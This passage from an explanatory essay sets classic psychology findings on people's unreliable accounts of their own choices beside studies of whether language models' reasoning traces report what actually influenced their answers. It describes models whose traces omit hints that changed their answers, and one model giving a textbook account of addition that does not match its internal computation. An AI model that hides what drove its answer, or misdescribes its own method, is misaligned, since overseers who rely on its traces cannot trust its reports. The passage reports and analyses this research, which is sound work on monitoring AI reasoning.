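Some people justified the swapped photograph by a feature that only the rejected woman had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons they gave for their real choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the experiment with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

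These experiments show that a fluent, detailed reason can be false, but they do not show that most everyday reasons are false. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the woman they had first chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. They had evidently remembered something about the original choice. The choices also had few consequences, and people may keep better track of decisions that matter to them.

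### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how researchers ask for it. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. They can also report some of what they attended to recently. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 17 by 45 can mention 315 (7 × 45) before reaching 765, because they need that number for the next step. The same person has no steps to report for 3 + 4, because the answer comes straight from memory. A person who has to explain their behaviour later may find it easier to work out a plausible reason than to remember the real one.

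People could not have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory. For example, experimenters asked people why they had accepted more electric shock than average, although nobody had compared themselves with the average while deciding. Similarly, the effect of position on which stockings shoppers chose appears only when researchers add up many people's choices, so no shopper could have observed it.

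The two sides also disagree about a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questions. Nisbett and Wilson doubt even those reports, because people who had earlier seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon reply that the people who didn't mention the hint had experienced the solution as a single step. Everyone who described more than one step also mentioned the hint.

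People who state a rule before acting usually follow it. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is an easier test than explaining a choice, because people can say what they will do without knowing what led them to choose it.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working on a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made people slower but had no detectable effect on how well they did (r = −0.03). Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved their performance, so it presumably changed how they were thinking. The results suggest that just thinking aloud generally doesn't change how people think, although some experiments have found that it makes it harder to recognize faces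 and solve problems that require insight. The results don't show that people mention everything that influenced them.

Ericsson and Simon expect people to leave things out when they report their thoughts, especially after practice. In one study, people learned pairs of words with the help of linking words from earlier lists. Those who practised for 10 further trials after mastering the pairs reported fewer of these links. Thinking aloud is therefore least informative about well-practised behaviour, including habits. Ericsson and Simon argue that these gaps do not invalidate what a report contains.

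### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers can test a language model's stated reasons more directly than a person's, because they can ask the model the same question twice and it won't remember the first time. They record its usual answer, then ask again with a hint that favours a different one, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the professor. The score counts only the questions where the hint changed the answer, so if it changes 40 answers out of 100 and 10 of those 40 traces mention it, the model scores 25 percent.

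Turpin and colleagues (2023) popularized this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A. Hints of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points, and the models gave other reasons for their wrong answers. Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to.

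Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested models trained with rewards to reason, adding six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both mentioned hints less often on the harder GPQA questions. Yet Boppana and colleagues found that R1 reached its answers to GPQA questions largely as it wrote. A model can therefore rely heavily on its trace and still fail to mention what influenced it, which is surprising if we expect traces to be most faithful where the model most needs them.

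*Lie to Me* (2026) applies the same design to a wider range of reasoning models with publicly available weights, because each earlier study had covered four models at most. The overall rate of acknowledging the hint was 69.7 or 82.6 percent, depending on which classifier judged the traces. These rates are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but they don't show that traces have become more faithful, because the studies used different models and judging methods, and changing the classifier alone moved the result by 13 percentage points.

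### What a missing hint shows

When a trace doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer, researchers often infer that the trace was a rationalisation, written to justify an answer the hint had already determined. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this mistakes an incomplete trace for an unfaithful one. A model's answer depends on a huge number of calculations spread across its layers, and no readable text could report them all.

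The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models. Each hint came from a professor, from hidden-looking metadata in the prompt, or from black squares that marked an option. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80 percent of the traces with a switched answer did not mention the hint.

They then replaced those traces with three dots and left the hint in the question. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of the combinations, and in 60 percent for one model with the black squares. Where the answer changed, the hint alone was not enough to produce the original answer, so the trace had made a difference. Another analysis estimated how much of the hint's effect passed through the trace and how much reached the answer directly. Some of the effect passed through traces that never mentioned the hint.

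A model that would normally answer B might read that a professor favours C, search harder for evidence for C, find an argument, and choose C. If removing the argument changes the answer back to B, the model deliberated, because its reasoning steps changed the answer. The reasoning trace correctly reports the argument but omits the professor's preference, which prompted the search. Much the same is true of a person who supports a gun ban and keeps thinking about an unwelcome result until they find an objection to it.

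However, most of the answers did not change when the dots replaced the trace. The test doesn't show whether those traces were rationalisations or whether the model could work through the same considerations in a single forward pass.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question, reasoning that an incomplete account should sometimes include the hint. With the professor's opinion, one model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 traces for close to 90 percent of questions. This sounds reassuring, but a low rate for single traces can produce it. If each trace has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

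1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89

A reader of only one trace would still miss the hint about seven times out of eight. Taking more samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints, so the argument from incompleteness works best for the professor hint.

The language model that judged the traces was also unreliable. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31 percent of the real ones. If a judge wrongly reports a mention in one trace out of ten, it has an 81 percent chance of reporting at least one across 16 traces, even when none of them mentions the hint. Such errors should have raised the results for the other hints too, so they probably don't explain the whole increase, but they make the 90 percent figure hard to trust.

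A trace that mentions a hint may also be unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model might mention the professor only when checking an answer it had reached another way. Maier's participants made a similar mistake when they credited the useless hint.

### How a model says it adds

In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared a model's description of its own method with the computation they could observe inside it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the calculation through its layers. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. If the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

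When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 into the tens column. This resembles the explanations in the *Rabbit, Run* experiment, because the model gave a common account of addition, which it could have learned from its training text, and that account didn't match what it had done. Ericsson and Simon would not expect a person who had simply remembered the sum to do much better, since that person would have no intermediate steps to report.

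The finding is weaker evidence against reasoning traces, because the model described its method after giving the answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used those words in later passes to calculate the sum, even though they were a false account of the calculation it actually did.

### Which of the two a trace resembles

A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud in that the model writes it before the final answer and doesn't have to recall it later. But Fox and his colleagues found that people did about as well in silence as when thinking aloud, whereas models often do much worse without a trace. In its effect on performance, a trace is closer to working on paper, where the written figures are part of the calculation.

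Models also learn from text people wrote for readers, and much of that text explains a conclusion the writer had already reached. A reasoning trace may therefore include steps a reader would expect, whether or not the model needed them to reach its answer. Reward training doesn't correct this if it scores only the final answer.

A model may settle on its answer before the trace ends, so a trace can begin like thinking aloud and end like an explanation given afterwards. Li and colleagues call much of the later text "confabulated". Psychologists use that word for sincere but invented explanations, but Li and colleagues mean only that the text came after the answer had stabilised.

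Ericsson and Simon distinguish information a person never attended to from information the person attended to but didn't report. Researchers could look for a similar difference in a model with the Jacobian lens in a hint experiment. If "professor" was in the J-space when the model chose its answer but never appeared in the trace, the model would have left out something it was poised to say. If swapping "professor" for another word in the J-space also changed the answer, the omitted information would have influenced the choice. A hint that never appeared in the J-space might have worked through more automatic processing, although the lens could have missed it.

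### Why readers may trust a long trace

People tend to trust reasoners who take their time. De Neys and Raoelison tested this in a study that compared people's ratings with ChatGPT's. People read short descriptions of someone solving complex problems, either quickly by intuition or slowly by deliberation, and rated that person's intelligence and trustworthiness. According to *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025), they preferred the slow reasoner even when both were described as equally accurate, for example at 95 percent. In one experiment, participants could win a bonus by betting on which reasoner would solve a problem, and they were far more likely to bet on the slow one.

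The preference for deliberation also appeared in samples from France and India. It persisted when people had only a few seconds to respond or had to remember a complicated pattern, so people seem to favour deliberation even without deliberating about it. The ChatGPT models showed the same preference.

This preference may be partly reasonable. People might doubt that a fast reasoner's past accuracy will carry over to an unfamiliar problem, and a reasoner who works through steps may be easier to check. These reasons apply to a language model only if its steps contributed to the answer and included what influenced it. The experiments with hints and edited traces show that neither condition can be assumed.

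De Neys and Raoelison did not show anyone a reasoning trace, and De Neys suggests studying the effect of long explanations on people's trust in AI. Until someone does, their results give reason to expect that readers will give a long trace too much credit. Researchers could test this by showing people the same answer with a short trace, a long one, or a long one padded with steps that did not affect the answer. They should also test the language models used to judge traces, because a model that also prefers visible effort would not correct a human reader's mistake.
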